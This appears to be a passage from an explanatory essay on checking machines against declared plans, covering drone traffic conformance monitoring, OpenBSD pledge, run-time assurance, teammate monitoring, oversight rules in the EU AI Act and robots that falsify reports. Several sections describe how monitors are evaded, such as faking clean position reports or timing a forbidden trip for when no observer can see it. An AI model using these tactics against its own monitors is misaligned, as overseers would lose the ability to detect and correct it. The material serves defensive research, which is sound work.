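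Suppose sound drones still change route on 2% of flights but do so without warning on only 0.2%, while unsound drones never announce a change. The likelihood ratio of an unannounced deviation is 0.60 / 0.002 = 300, and the probability of trouble after one is about 75%. In 10,000 flights, the operator now has about 80 unannounced deviations to investigate instead of 258, and 60 of them are trouble. She catches as many unsound drones as before, and the drones can still change route to avoid storms.

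The weak point is the assumption that unsound drones do not announce changes. Suppose half of the unsound drones that deviate announce the change and give a plausible reason, perhaps because an attacker has learned that announcements prevent questions. About 178 sound drones and 30 unsound ones then announce a change, so about 14% of announced changes come from unsound drones. If the operator accepts every announced change without checking, she misses half of the unsound drones she would otherwise have caught.

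She therefore needs to be able to check the reason. "Strong wind at pylon 30" is a good reason because a weather station on the pylon can confirm or refute it. "Route optimised" is a poor one, even when it is true, because from her desk she can't tell a real improvement from an excuse. The check should also use a source that the drone doesn't control. If the only evidence of wind is the drone's wind sensor, a faulty sensor could both cause the deviation and confirm the excuse for it.

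### How tight should the commitment be?

A filed route needs some tolerance because no drone follows it exactly. Suppose the operator allows a corridor around the route and treats anything outside it as a deviation. With a narrower corridor, she catches more faulty or hijacked drones but also flags more sound ones that a gust has pushed off course.

| Corridor | Unsound drones caught, out of 100 | Sound drones flagged, out of 9,900 | Chance that a flagged drone is unsound |
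|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Medium | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Narrow | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The medium corridor is the one from the original example. Narrowing it catches 20 more unsound drones but causes 792 more false alarms, each of which means a needless landing. If missing an unsound drone is 20 times as bad as a needless landing, the change isn't quite worthwhile, because the extra catches make up for only 400 needless landings. Of all the drones the narrow corridor flags, 7% are unsound, which is above the 5% threshold. This average hides the problem because most of those unsound drones would have left the medium corridor anyway.

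Moving the boundary only exchanges misses for false alarms. To reduce both, the operator needs better evidence. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, looked at what happens when a controller can see more than an aircraft's position. They treat departure from a clearance as a fault to detect, and measure it with a "conformance residual":

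CR = (1/n) × Σ |observed − expected| / allowed deviation

The sum runs over n signals, such as position and heading. A value above 1 counts as non-conforming.

In a simulation, an aircraft that was supposed to turn at a waypoint flew straight on at 300 knots. Using position alone, the method detected the missed turn 23 seconds after it should have begun, when the aircraft had flown about 3.5 km further. Adding the direction of travel cut this to 8 seconds, and adding the roll angle as well cut it to 4. Using position and the target track (the direction the autopilot is trying to fly), the method detected the missed turn in less than a second.

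The target track works so well because it shows what the aircraft is about to do. An aircraft takes time to move off its route, but its autopilot has the wrong target from the moment it should have started turning. Similarly, if a drone shares its next waypoint, observers can spot a mistake before the drone flies anywhere it shouldn't.

Faster detection had drawbacks. The roll angle added noise, which makes false alarms more likely. The target track is most useful when the controller knows exactly when the turn should start, but pilots and flight computers both introduce delays. When Reynolds and Hansman simulated an aircraft that turned 60 seconds late, the roll signal spiked twice, first when the expected turn didn't happen and again when the aircraft turned while the model predicted straight flight.

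Averaging can also hide a deviation. Suppose the limit is 50 metres and a drone is 60 metres off its route but flying exactly parallel to it. Its position scores 1.2 and its heading scores 0, so the average is 0.6 and the drone passes. Reynolds and Hansman mention an alternative that keeps each difference separate, which seems safer when any single difference could put the drone near a crew.

### Working out the cause

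*UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, distinguishes between faults, anomalies and failures. A fault is a defect in the system, an anomaly is a deviation in its behaviour, and a failure is the resulting loss of function. Leaving a filed route is an anomaly. It can warn of a fault before a failure occurs, but it can also happen without a fault.

The drone might have malfunctioned, or an attacker might be steering it. It might be working properly and sensibly avoiding a storm. Or the plan might be bad, with a route that runs through a new building, so any competent drone would leave it. These causes call for different responses. Landing the drone makes sense if a motor is failing, but if the plan is bad, the next drone will have the same problem.

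Crewed aviation suggests how varied the causes can be. D'Agostino (2005), in *Homeland Security*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, reported about 3,400 violations of restricted American airspace between September 12, 2001 and the end of 2004. Pilots had diverted around bad weather, made navigational errors or failed to check for new restrictions. Sometimes the authorities had imposed a restriction with little warning while the pilot was in the air. Terrorists might also enter deliberately, to test the response or to attack. Fox News, covering the findings, described almost all the violations as inadvertent. Innocent violations are still common. NORAD (2026), the US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace, announced on June 11 that it had responded to more than a dozen incursions around New York and New Jersey that month. Its director of operations said pilots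 could avoid most violations by planning properly before take-off.

Restricted airspace serves a purpose close to that of a commitment. As D'Agostino explained, the restrictions are meant to keep ordinary traffic out so that agencies can more easily identify a pilot with hostile intent. Innocent aircraft are less likely to be there but still can be, so the agencies look for more evidence. If an aircraft has left its planned path but isn't heading for the protected site, controllers may watch it and try to contact the pilot. If its speed or direction suggests a threat, military aircraft may intercept it. Officials may also interview the pilot after landing.

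The drone's operator can use further evidence in the same way. Suppose the weather station records strong gusts during 80% of the deviations by sound drones but only 10% of those by unsound ones. If the air was calm, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, and the probability that the drone is unsound rises from 23% to about 58%. If it was gusty, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.80, and the probability falls to about 4%. This one easy check settles most cases fairly well, as long as gusts don't tend to cause faults.

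Reynolds and Hansman suggest comparing the aircraft's movements with several explanations at once, which they call "intent inferencing". For the late turn, they tested four explanations: the aircraft was following its plan, flying straight on, heading for the kind of wrong waypoint that had caused past errors, or skipping a waypoint. The method calculates a residual for each explanation and discards those that fit badly. "Flying straight on" fitted best until the aircraft turned, and then the original plan fitted best. The method can identify where an aircraft is going, but not who chose the destination.

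#### Telling a fault from an attack

Comparing records from different parts of the system helps separate malfunction from compromise. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for networks of small power sources, such as solar panels, in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*. They compared the measurement at the device, the network packet that carried it and the log of the application that received it, and then traced the value through the application's calculations.

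- In a case of equipment failure, all three records agreed, but the value was far outside its normal range.
- In an attack that injected false data, the device had measured about 1.16 million, while the packet and the log both showed about 1.43 million. Someone had changed the number on the way.
- In an attack on the application's memory, the three records agreed and looked normal, but a later calculation gave a result that didn't follow from them.

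A similar comparison for the drone would use its position measured by ground radar, the position reported to the operator and the drone's log of the commands it obeyed. A log entry for a southward command that the operator never sent suggests a takeover. If the log contains only northward commands but the radar shows the drone drifting south, a weak motor or a strong wind is more likely. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes MAYDAY, a crash-analysis tool that similarly compares a drone's physical path with its firmware logs to distinguish pilot error, outside disturbances and bugs in the control software.

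Ahsan and colleagues also constructed a case that defeats their method, in which equipment had failed and an attacker had also slightly altered the packet. The records no longer agreed, so the method diagnosed false data and missed the failure. A drone can be both broken and under attack, so looking for a single cause is risky. All five of their cases used synthetic event records, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't measure how often it would be right. Comparing records also works only if the attacker hasn't changed all of them, which is harder to guarantee when the drone itself supplies most of them.

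### Faults that stay on the route

In the original example, 40 of the 100 unsound drones never leave the route, so checking the route cannot reveal them. A drone can fly the northern line perfectly with a dead camera, or while an outsider is copying its pictures. An attacker who knows what the operator checks also has a reason to keep the drone on course, so the 60% figure may be too high for takeovers even if it is right for malfunctions.

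The remedy is to have the drone commit to more than a route. It could declare how many pictures it will take, how much power it will use and which computers it will contact. Each declaration can help reveal some faults, but it also adds to the risk of false alarms, because a sound drone will sometimes break it. If a drone makes ten independent declarations and breaks each on 2% of sound flights, it will break at least one on about 18% of those flights. Adding a few declarations that cover likely faults is therefore better than declaring everything measurable.

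### Declared rules and learned habits

Instead of relying on declarations, the operator could collect records of normal flights and have software flag anything unusual. Researchers on intrusion detection have compared the two approaches for decades. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, calls a system specification-based if people write down rules for expected behaviour, and anomaly-based if it looks for abnormal behaviour. Signature-based systems look for the marks of known attacks, and hybrids combine methods.

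In 1997, Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt made an early case for using specifications to protect Unix programs that run with special privileges, which attackers can exploit to take over a computer. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that looking for known attacks is useful only after someone has found the vulnerability, and such vulnerabilities are often subtle. If a specification states what a program may do, a monitor can detect when the program does something else, even if the attack is new. Mitchell and Chen applied the idea to drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes how they wrote rules for a drone and had a neighbouring drone or a remote computer check that it followed them.

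Learned detectors could also catch new attacks without anyone having to write rules. But Axelsson pointed out that an attacker may be able to gradually train such a system to treat misconduct as normal. Test results for these detectors can also be misleading. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99% for machine-learning detectors for industrial control systems, but developers had typically trained them on the same types of attack that they used for testing. When *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) left attack types out of the training data, detection of some of them fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

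*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) compared rules with learned models on the same simulated flights. It used 44 rules, such as limits on throttle during each phase of flight, and five learned models that voted on whether each reading was abnormal. The table gives the percentage of abnormal readings that each approach flagged, and the last row gives false alarms.

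| Condition | Rules | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Wind too strong to finish the mission | 99.4% | 75.1% |
| Weaker wind, mission finished | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| Motor power cut to 70% | 28.1% | 64.3% |
| Roll sensor stuck at its maximum | 100% | 100% |
| Barometer stuck at zero | 100% | 2.5% |
| Engine shut off in flight | 98.6% | 91.9% |
| Normal flight (false alarms) | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The stuck barometer shows the advantage of a rule most clearly. One rule required the barometer's status to be 1, so a constant zero broke it at every reading. The learned models mostly reacted to changes, and the stuck value never changed during the flight. The learned models were more useful for the weak motor. The drone became slightly unstable but stayed within the limits declared in the rules, and the models detected a pattern that no rule covered. Combining the two approaches, so that either could flag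 a reading, raised detection of the weak motor to 68%.

The comparison is imperfect because Tan and colleagues extracted most of their rules automatically from flight logs and added only some from experts. The extracted rules are themselves a kind of learned habit, expressed in a form that people can read. Tan and colleagues also used wind to imitate the instability that faults cause, but a drone flying in real wind may have no fault. For an operator trying to find broken drones, flagging 97% of readings in windy weather could mean many false alarms. Most false alarms in normal flight were isolated readings, so Tan and colleagues suggest alerting the operator only when several in a row are abnormal, but this would not reduce false alarms in a steady wind.

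More recent work on network security also supports using specifications, though less directly. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026), a language model writes a specification and a compiler turns it into detection rules. The rules caught 81.5% of attacks with no false alarms on the test traffic. In two other systems, a language model wrote the rules directly. Those rules caught 72.7% and 69.5% of attacks, with false-alarm rates of 5.3% and 0.5%. Methods that relied on samples of harmless traffic did worse when tested on new harmless traffic. But these specifications appear to describe attacks on known vulnerabilities, not what a device has committed to do, so the result mainly supports precise rules over loose ones.

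A commitment can expose suspicious behaviour that general rules and learned habits would miss. Suppose a drone commits to a northern route but flies south. If sound drones have flown all 16 routes in the past, the southern route looks normal to a model trained on those flights, and it breaks no general rule about how drones fly. It is suspicious only because this drone committed to going north. The operator can still run a learned detector alongside the filed route, to look for odd vibrations or power use that nobody thought to declare.

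Operators can also use a broken rule to decide where to look for the fault. Tan and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to work out what was wrong with simulated flights. Eighteen identified the problem when given the list of broken rules, compared with three when given the raw data. The study did not compare the rules with alerts from a learned model, which would have shown only that a reading was abnormal.

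## Where are machines already checked against declared behaviour?

Several systems already compare a machine's behaviour with something declared in advance. Traffic services check drones against declared blocks of airspace, and the OpenBSD operating system checks programs against lists of permitted operations. Some aircraft carry a simple controller that takes over when the main one gets too close to a limit, and researchers have built software agents that check on one another. These designs respond to deviations very differently, largely because a false alarm does much more harm in some settings than in others.

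### Flight plans and clearances

A pilot files a flight plan before departure but must then follow the controller's clearance, which may give a different route or height and can change during the flight. The controller compares the aircraft's track with the clearance, often with software that highlights deviations, and usually responds to a deviation by radioing the pilot. Noticing a deviation can take a while. In the missed turn that Reynolds and Hansman simulated, a check on position alone took 23 seconds to detect the error.

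A drone has no pilot on board to call, and one operator may fly several at once. Drone traffic services therefore ask for a more exact declaration and leave more of the checking to software.

### Drones that reserve blocks of airspace

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) sets the rules for "U-space", airspace in which drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services. Before each flight, the operator asks a service provider for authorisation. The provider checks that the drone won't be in the same place at the same time as another authorised flight. If it accepts the request, it states how far the drone may deviate from the authorised flight. When the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation, and the flight may start once the provider confirms.

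EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says in its guidance that a drone operator commits to the terms of a flight authorisation when activating it. The operator, not the drone, is therefore bound by the commitment, which avoids the question of whether a drone can have obligations. The provider may change the terms in flight by updating the authorisation, for example to make way for a crewed aircraft in an emergency. An operator who can't stay within the limits has to request a new authorisation.

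ASTM International's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), better known as F3548, sets out how providers can share these plans. The operator declares an "operational intent", one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A drone following a power line might have a chain of overlapping blocks, while one photographing a substation might have a single block and fly anywhere inside it.

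When a provider declares blocks of airspace instead of a path, other providers don't need to know how well the drone holds its course in wind, because the first provider has already allowed for that in drawing the blocks. But larger blocks leave less airspace for everyone else.

Each operational intent is in one of five states:

- Accepted: the provider has checked the plan against other flights and made it available to their providers.
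- Activated: the operator has announced that the flight is starting.
- Nonconforming: the drone is outside its blocks, or its position reports have stopped for too long.
- Contingent: the drone can no longer keep to its plan.
- Ended: the drone has finished with the airspace.

Suppose the inspection drone drifts out of its block. Its provider changes the flight's state to Nonconforming and adds a new block covering the area where it expects the drone to go. It then notifies the providers of nearby flights, who can now ask for the drone's live position. They can't do this while the drone is conforming. If the drone gets back inside its original block, its provider removes the extra one and changes the state back to Activated.

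If the drone stays outside its blocks beyond a time limit, or the operator reports that she has lost control, the flight becomes Contingent and can't return to Activated. The provider replaces the original blocks with its best estimate of where the drone might go, which could be anywhere within the drone's remaining range.

This seems a good way to handle a broken commitment, because it gives the other operators a new prediction to replace the one that failed. They decide for themselves whether to reroute.

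ASTM International also allows for work in places where the drone's radio link doesn't reach, such as inside an electricity transmission tower. With the regulator's approval, an operator can confirm by eye that the drone is where it should be and report this to the traffic service provider. A power-line drone might need this arrangement quite often, and the provider would then be relying on reports from the operator it is supposed to check.

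#### How strict the check is

EASA recommends that the blocks be large enough to contain the flight 95% of the time. A provider should confirm non-conformance when the drone is outside its authorised volume, including the allowed deviation, more than 5% of the time. It should alert the operator within 5 seconds of detecting non-conformance, and meet that target 99% of the time.

The 5-second limit doesn't cover the time needed to detect the problem, and the guidance doesn't set a period for measuring the 5%. If a provider measured it over a half-hour flight, the drone could spend 90 seconds outside its volume before the provider confirmed the problem. At 10 metres per second, it would fly 900 metres in that time. The guidance also lets providers send an early warning when a drone approaches the edge of its volume, which might be more useful to the crew at pylon 30 than an alert sent after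 the problem is confirmed.

These figures are targets, so they don't show how quickly real services detect deviations or how many false alarms they raise. ASTM International estimates that coordinating flights in advance makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how often drones leave their plans and how many operators take part. That estimate comes from a safety analysis with stated assumptions. It covers the whole process of keeping planned flights apart, so it doesn't show what live monitoring adds.

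Providers can also check an operator's record over many flights. If her drones leave their blocks too often, she may be drawing the blocks badly, overestimating how well the drones fly or following poor procedures. It would be hard to tell a bad plan from a faulty drone by checking one flight, but a long record makes it easier.

The European Commission requires four services in all U-space airspace, including flight authorisation and traffic information, but lets each EU member state decide whether to require live conformance monitoring. Where a state doesn't require it, operators must still keep to their declared limits, but no provider has to monitor whether they do.

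Where the service exists, the provider alerts the operator, other operators nearby, other providers and the relevant air traffic units. Under EASA's guidance, the provider can't give instructions such as "climb" or "hold position", and the operator remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

### Programs that give up what they won't need

The penalty for breaking a declaration is much harsher in OpenBSD, a free operating system. A program normally has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to affect anything outside itself, such as by opening a file or a network connection. The manual page *pledge(2)* describes a system call that a program can use to give up most of the others.

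The kernel sorts its operations into about three dozen groups. A program calls pledge to list the groups it will still need, and the rest become unavailable. If the program later tries to use an operation from another group, the kernel usually kills it with a signal that the program can't intercept.

For example, a program might count the insulators in the drone's pictures. It opens the pictures and a results file, then pledges to use only "stdio", a group that covers basic memory management and files that are already open. Suppose an attacker has doctored a picture to exploit a bug, and takes over the program when it reads that picture. If the attacker then tries to send the pictures to another computer, the kernel kills the program. The attacker can't withdraw the pledge first, because a program can only tighten the limits it has pledged to keep.

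People wrote the Unix specifications described earlier for other people's programs. With pledge, the program's author writes the promises into the code and can tighten them as the program moves from setup to its main work. The kernel checks the promises, so enforcement doesn't depend on the program itself.

A sound program should never need an ability its author has given up, so an attempt to use one suggests either an attack or a mistake. The mistake may be in the pledge itself. If the author forgot that the program sometimes has to look up an internet address, the kernel will kill the program when it tries to do so. Where possible, the kernel also saves a snapshot of the program's memory, which can help the author work out what happened.

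Pledge has several gaps:

- A program can ask for an error message in place of being killed. The forbidden operation still fails, but a hijacked program stays alive and can try something else.
- If a program has permission to start another program, the new one begins with no restrictions unless the first has set some for it. OpenBSD says only that it "hopefully makes a new pledge soon".
- The groups are broad, and their boundaries can be surprising. A program allowed to use local sockets, a way for programs on one computer to communicate, can create one anywhere in the file system even if it has given up writing files.

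A hijacked program can also misuse whatever access it kept. The attacker in the example could still write a false insulator count into the results file. The drone that flies its filed route with a dead camera has the same weakness.

### A simple controller in reserve

Stopping the software that flies a drone would be dangerous unless something else could take over, so run-time assurance provides a replacement. ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021) describes a method for aircraft in which a safety monitor watches a complex function, or its effect on the aircraft, during flight. If the function isn't working correctly or is steering the aircraft into an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. Engineers can use this method instead of, or in addition to, proving in advance that the complex function is safe.

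The complex function might be a learned controller that finds efficient paths around pylons but is too complicated to test fully. The recovery function might only be able to brake and hover. The designers declare a limit in advance, such as a minimum distance from the wires, and the learned controller may do anything within that limit.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit, because stopping takes time. If the drone is flying straight towards the boundary at speed v, the recovery function starts braking after a delay τ, and the drone then slows at a constant rate a, the distance it needs is

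d = vτ + v² / (2a)

With a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, covering 5 metres during the delay and 10 while braking. At 20 metres per second, it needs 50 metres, covering 10 during the delay and 40 while braking. Doubling the speed more than triples the distance at which the monitor has to intervene.

Some of these takeovers will be unnecessary because the complex controller was about to brake anyway. ASTM International's design practices include minimising false or nuisance triggers. The monitor has to step in early enough to keep the drone inside the limit, but not so early that it makes the better controller pointless.

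US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014, in which the human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain and takes over just before the pilot would have to pull up. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 from a dive after a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness. Its designers gave staying out of the pilot's way a higher priority than preventing collisions, because pilots tend to switch off a system that interrupts ordinary flying.

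Run-time assurance works without identifying why the complex controller is misbehaving, so the same monitor can respond to a bug, a broken sensor or an attacker. But the monitor needs its own reliable information. If it shares a faulty position sensor with the controller, it may register a drone as being at a safe distance when the drone is about to hit the wires. The monitor also won't trigger if a drone inspects the wrong line while staying well clear of every limit.

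### Teammates that watch one another

Each of these designs compares a machine with a plan or a limit. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, instead had members of a team compare themselves with one another. In the 1990s they worked with software pilots for simulated helicopters, and the pilots kept failing in ways their developers hadn't foreseen.

In one simulation run, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a way-point, where two attackers would land while a scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker failed to detect the way-point and flew on with the scout, while the other landed. In another run, an attacker never received the scout's message to join it and stayed behind indefinitely. The software pilots didn't detect either failure. People watching usually saw quickly that something was wrong, even when they didn't know what, because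 one helicopter was doing something different from its partner.

Kaminka and Tambe gave the pilots a similar ability. Each pilot knows the plans the team might follow and which of them all members should carry out together. It watches a teammate, works out which plans would explain the teammate's behaviour, and compares them with its own. If the two are following different team plans, something has gone wrong. This method doesn't depend on radio messages, so it still works when the fault is a broken radio.

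The same behaviour can fit more than one plan. The scout flies forward both before and after it reaches the way-point, so an attacker can't tell from the scout's flight whether it has detected the way-point. Kaminka and Tambe tried having the pilot settle such cases by preferring explanations in which the team agreed, and also by preferring ones in which the team disagreed.

Tests covered every combination of helicopters detecting or missing the way-point, and the team disagreed in six of the eight cases.

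| Who monitors, and which explanation they prefer | Disagreements caught, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, agreement | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker, disagreement | 6 | 2 |
| The scout, agreement | 6 | 0 |
| All three, agreement | 6 | 0 |

When the attacker preferred agreement, it missed the two cases in which both attackers were following one plan and the scout another. The scout caught these because the attackers fly under one plan and land under the other, so it could see the difference. An attacker could also use both preferences and investigate, perhaps by radio, only when they led to different answers, which would happen in four of the eight cases.

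Kaminka and Tambe proved that teammates who should all be following the same plan can catch every disagreement, without false alarms, if three conditions hold: for any two plans, at least one member's behaviour visibly differs between them; all the members watch those whose behaviour distinguishes the plans; and no member rules out the plan a teammate is actually following. A designer can therefore make a team easier to check by choosing plans that look different from outside. Where two plans look the same, the members can confirm by radio which one they are following.

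The method fails when every team member makes the same mistake. In one of the eight cases, all three helicopters missed the way-point and flew on together. Their behaviour matched, so the monitor had nothing to detect. Drones running the same faulty software could easily make a shared error like this, and comparing their flight with a filed route would catch it.

When a pilot detects a disagreement, the pilot itself may be at fault. The attacker that missed the way-point can see that its partner has landed, infer that the partner detected the way-point, and either land too or ask. The pilots were less reliable at working out the cause of a disagreement than at detecting it. In the tests based on the lost radio message, the scout detected all three disagreements, but in one it wrongly concluded that headquarters had ordered the attackers to land.

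These tests covered variations on two failures in a simulation, so they show that the reasoning works but not how often it would work with real aircraft. Kaminka and Tambe also used game logs to measure how long disagreements lasted in simulated soccer. After one player switched to a new team plan, a group of three defensive players on their 1997 team took an average of 32.8 time steps to agree again without communication and 5.8 with it. The equivalent group on the 1998 team, whose players were better at perceiving the field, took 13.3 without communication and 3.7 with it. Better perception made up for only some of the missing communication.

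### Prevented, stopped or reported

| Design | Does it prevent the deviation? | Does it stop the machine? | Who finds out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone traffic services | No | No | The operator, other operators nearby, other providers and air traffic units |
| Pledge | Yes, for operations the program has given up | Usually, by killing the program | Anyone who reads the system's records |
| Run-time assurance | Yes, if it takes over in time | It replaces the complex controller | Depends on the design |
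| Teammates watching one another | No | No, though a member may correct itself | The teammate that notices, and anyone it tells |

The harm a false alarm can do explains much of the difference. If the kernel kills a program by mistake, someone can restart it. A traffic service that cut a drone's motors whenever the drone left its block would sometimes drop a working drone on the people below. Run-time assurance can intervene with less risk because it switches to a safer controller, although this still interrupts the inspection.

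Preventing a deviation can also hide a fault. Suppose a failing controller pushes the drone towards the edge of its block ten times in one flight, and the recovery function turns it back each time. The drone never leaves the block, so the flight looks normal to the traffic service. ASTM International permits something similar in F3548, where the operator of a drone with approved equipment for monitoring and correcting its course may only need to report failures of that equipment.

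The drone should therefore record each takeover and report it to the operator, even when the takeover worked. OpenBSD keeps a similar record in its log of past programs, which marks any that the kernel killed for breaking a pledge. A drone's operator would need to see the record sooner, preferably before the next flight.

### Whose job is it to notice?

A report is of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many systems used in hiring and some that help run electricity supplies. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations and monitor it, including to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to disregard its output and stop it.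 Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An overseer will find it hard to recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect. A declared plan is one way to tell them, though Article 14 doesn't require one.

As passed, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to its system. The Act leaves AI that serves as a safety component of a civil drone to aviation law, which has to take requirements such as Article 14 into account.

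The US Department of Defense limits weapons in a comparable way in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon system must complete an engagement within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. These limits resemble a drone's block of airspace, except that the weapon itself must respond when it can't stay within them.

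The directive also requires the controls to show trained operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It incorporates the department's AI principles, which call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage systems that behave in unintended ways. These duties fall mostly on the people who design, test and approve the weapons. The directive is internal policy, so the department can revise the duties itself.

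Neither Article 14 nor the directive sets a time limit for an overseer to notice a problem. EASA's 5-second target for drones covers only sending the alert, which the operator still has to read.

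## What if a compromised machine lies about keeping to its plan?

Checking whether a machine is keeping to its plan requires knowing where it is, and often the only source is the machine itself. A drone traffic service relies on position reports from the drone or its operator. If an attacker takes over the drone and flies it south while it keeps reporting positions along its planned route north, the service finds no deviation.

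If a compromised machine can fake a clean record, the record is almost no evidence of whether the machine is sound. In the earlier example, sound drones kept to the route on 98% of flights. If a hijacked drone always reports that it stayed on the route, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, so the record barely changes the odds that the drone has been hijacked.

The drone could also falsify its sensor readings, so asking for them doesn't solve the problem. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a compromised robot that moves left and reports a strong wind from the right to make the movement look proper. The researchers examined 34 published methods for coordinating groups of robots, and in every one a compromised member could mislead the group with false information. In one simulation, 10 compromised robots out of 125 kept uncompromised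 robots away from their destination by sending false positions.

### Robots that report on each other

An attacker who controls one robot can falsify its reports but can't change what the other robots see. *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) uses this to protect a factory floor. A central planner gives every robot a path, so it can work out which robots should come close enough to see each other, and when. The robots report their sightings, and an alarm goes off if an expected sighting is missing or a robot is seen where it shouldn't be.

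A compromised robot leaves its planned path to enter a forbidden area, such as one where people are working, and reports that it is still on the path. This is now usually called a plan-deviation attack.

Ordinary plans offer little protection because planning software searches for short paths, so any useful sightings are accidental. In tests on random 8×8 grids, 89% to 98% of ordinary plans, depending on the number of robots, let one compromised robot reach a forbidden square without changing any sightings. The attacker knew the whole plan.

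Wardega, Tron and Li therefore had software search for "attack-proof" plans, in which every route to a forbidden square disturbs the sightings. With two robots on a 5×5 grid, 12 of the 50 ordinary plans were already safe, and the software found attack-proof plans for 36 of the other 38. With five robots on a 15×15 grid, it succeeded in only 7 of 50 cases and reached the two-hour limit in the other 43. An attack-proof plan may also not exist. Nita-Rotaru notes in *(Byzantine) Attacks and Defenses in Multi-Robot Systems* that where one does, the robots may take longer to finish their work.

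### Announcing less of the plan

Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *HoLA Robots*, kept the sightings but went back to ordinary paths. Their planner instead limits how much of the plan the robots learn in advance. The method depends on four definitions:

- A plan gives the location of every robot at every time step. Two robots may not occupy the same location or use the same connection between locations at the same time.
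- A deviation is a period in which one robot leaves its part of the plan and then rejoins it, while the others carry on as planned. It is a forbidden deviation if the robot enters a forbidden area. (This is narrower than the sense of "deviation" used so far, which covers any departure from declared behaviour.)
- A co-observation is one robot's sighting of another, which it includes in its report to the planner.
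- A horizon-limiting announcement reveals so little of the plan that, for every forbidden deviation, the plan could still continue in some way that would expose it.

In a small example, two warehouse robots move on a 4×4 grid with columns a to d and rows 1 to 4. Each can see the squares that share a side with its own. The red robot, which an attacker controls, is supposed to wait at a1 for four steps. Square c1 is forbidden, but the red robot has just enough time to go there and back if it moves straight along the bottom row. The blue robot is honest and is on its way from c4 to a4.

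| Time | Red robot's plan | Red robot's forbidden trip | Blue robot's real path | Another path the blue robot could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | a1 | c4 | c4 |
| 1 | a1 | b1 | b4 | b4 |
| 2 | a1 | c1 | a4 | b3 |
| 3 | a1 | b1 | a4 | b2 |
| 4 | a1 | a1 | a4 | b2 |

If the planner announces the blue robot's whole path, the attacker can tell that it will never come near the bottom row. The red robot can then make the trip and report "a1" throughout.

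If the planner announces only the first step, the attacker knows that the blue robot will be at b4 at time 1 but not where it will go next. The blue robot might come down column b and reach b2 at time 3, when the red robot would be beside it at b1. An attacker who wants to be sure of going unnoticed will leave the red robot where it is.

The planner can safely announce only one step at first. Announcing two would reveal too much, because a blue robot at a4 at time 2 can't get close enough to see the trip. At time 1, the red robot no longer has time to reach c1 and return, so the planner can announce the other three steps. The blue robot never has to go to b2, whereas an attack-proof plan would have sent it there.

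If every announcement is horizon-limiting, an attacker who acts only when certain of escaping notice will never attempt a forbidden deviation. This is the main theorem, and it follows almost directly from the definition, since some possible continuation would always reveal the attack. Checking that an announcement is horizon-limiting is much harder, because dozens of robots could continue in an enormous number of ways.

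To avoid listing all of these, Wardega and colleagues use an algorithm that treats each robot in turn as the suspect. It moves the robots along their announced paths and, where those end, tracks every square each robot could have reached. It finds the earliest time another robot might see the suspect, then looks for a forbidden trip that would fit in before then. If there is none, the announcement passes. The algorithm may reject a safe announcement, but Wardega and colleagues prove that it never passes an unsafe one. After a rejection, the planner tries a shorter announcement.

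### Results on the warehouse benchmark

The tests used 100 randomly generated 32×32 grids, with about 200 obstacles and between 10 and 100 robots. Checking the announcements averaged 48 seconds with 10 robots and 2.11 minutes with 100, and never took more than 6 minutes. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 2 minutes for 100 robots, which doesn't match these results. The algorithm can check several robots at once, so an eight-core processor could cut the longest check to about 45 seconds. Planning the paths took up to a minute. These times seem practical for a warehouse that plans well ahead, but less so for one where new tasks keep changing the plan.

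When the planner announced one step at a time, the algorithm could confirm that about 98% of cases were safe from an attacker who acts only when certain of success. With long announcements, the share fell to about 90%. The share was higher on crowded grids, staying at or above 95% with more than 70 robots but dropping to about 70% with only 10.

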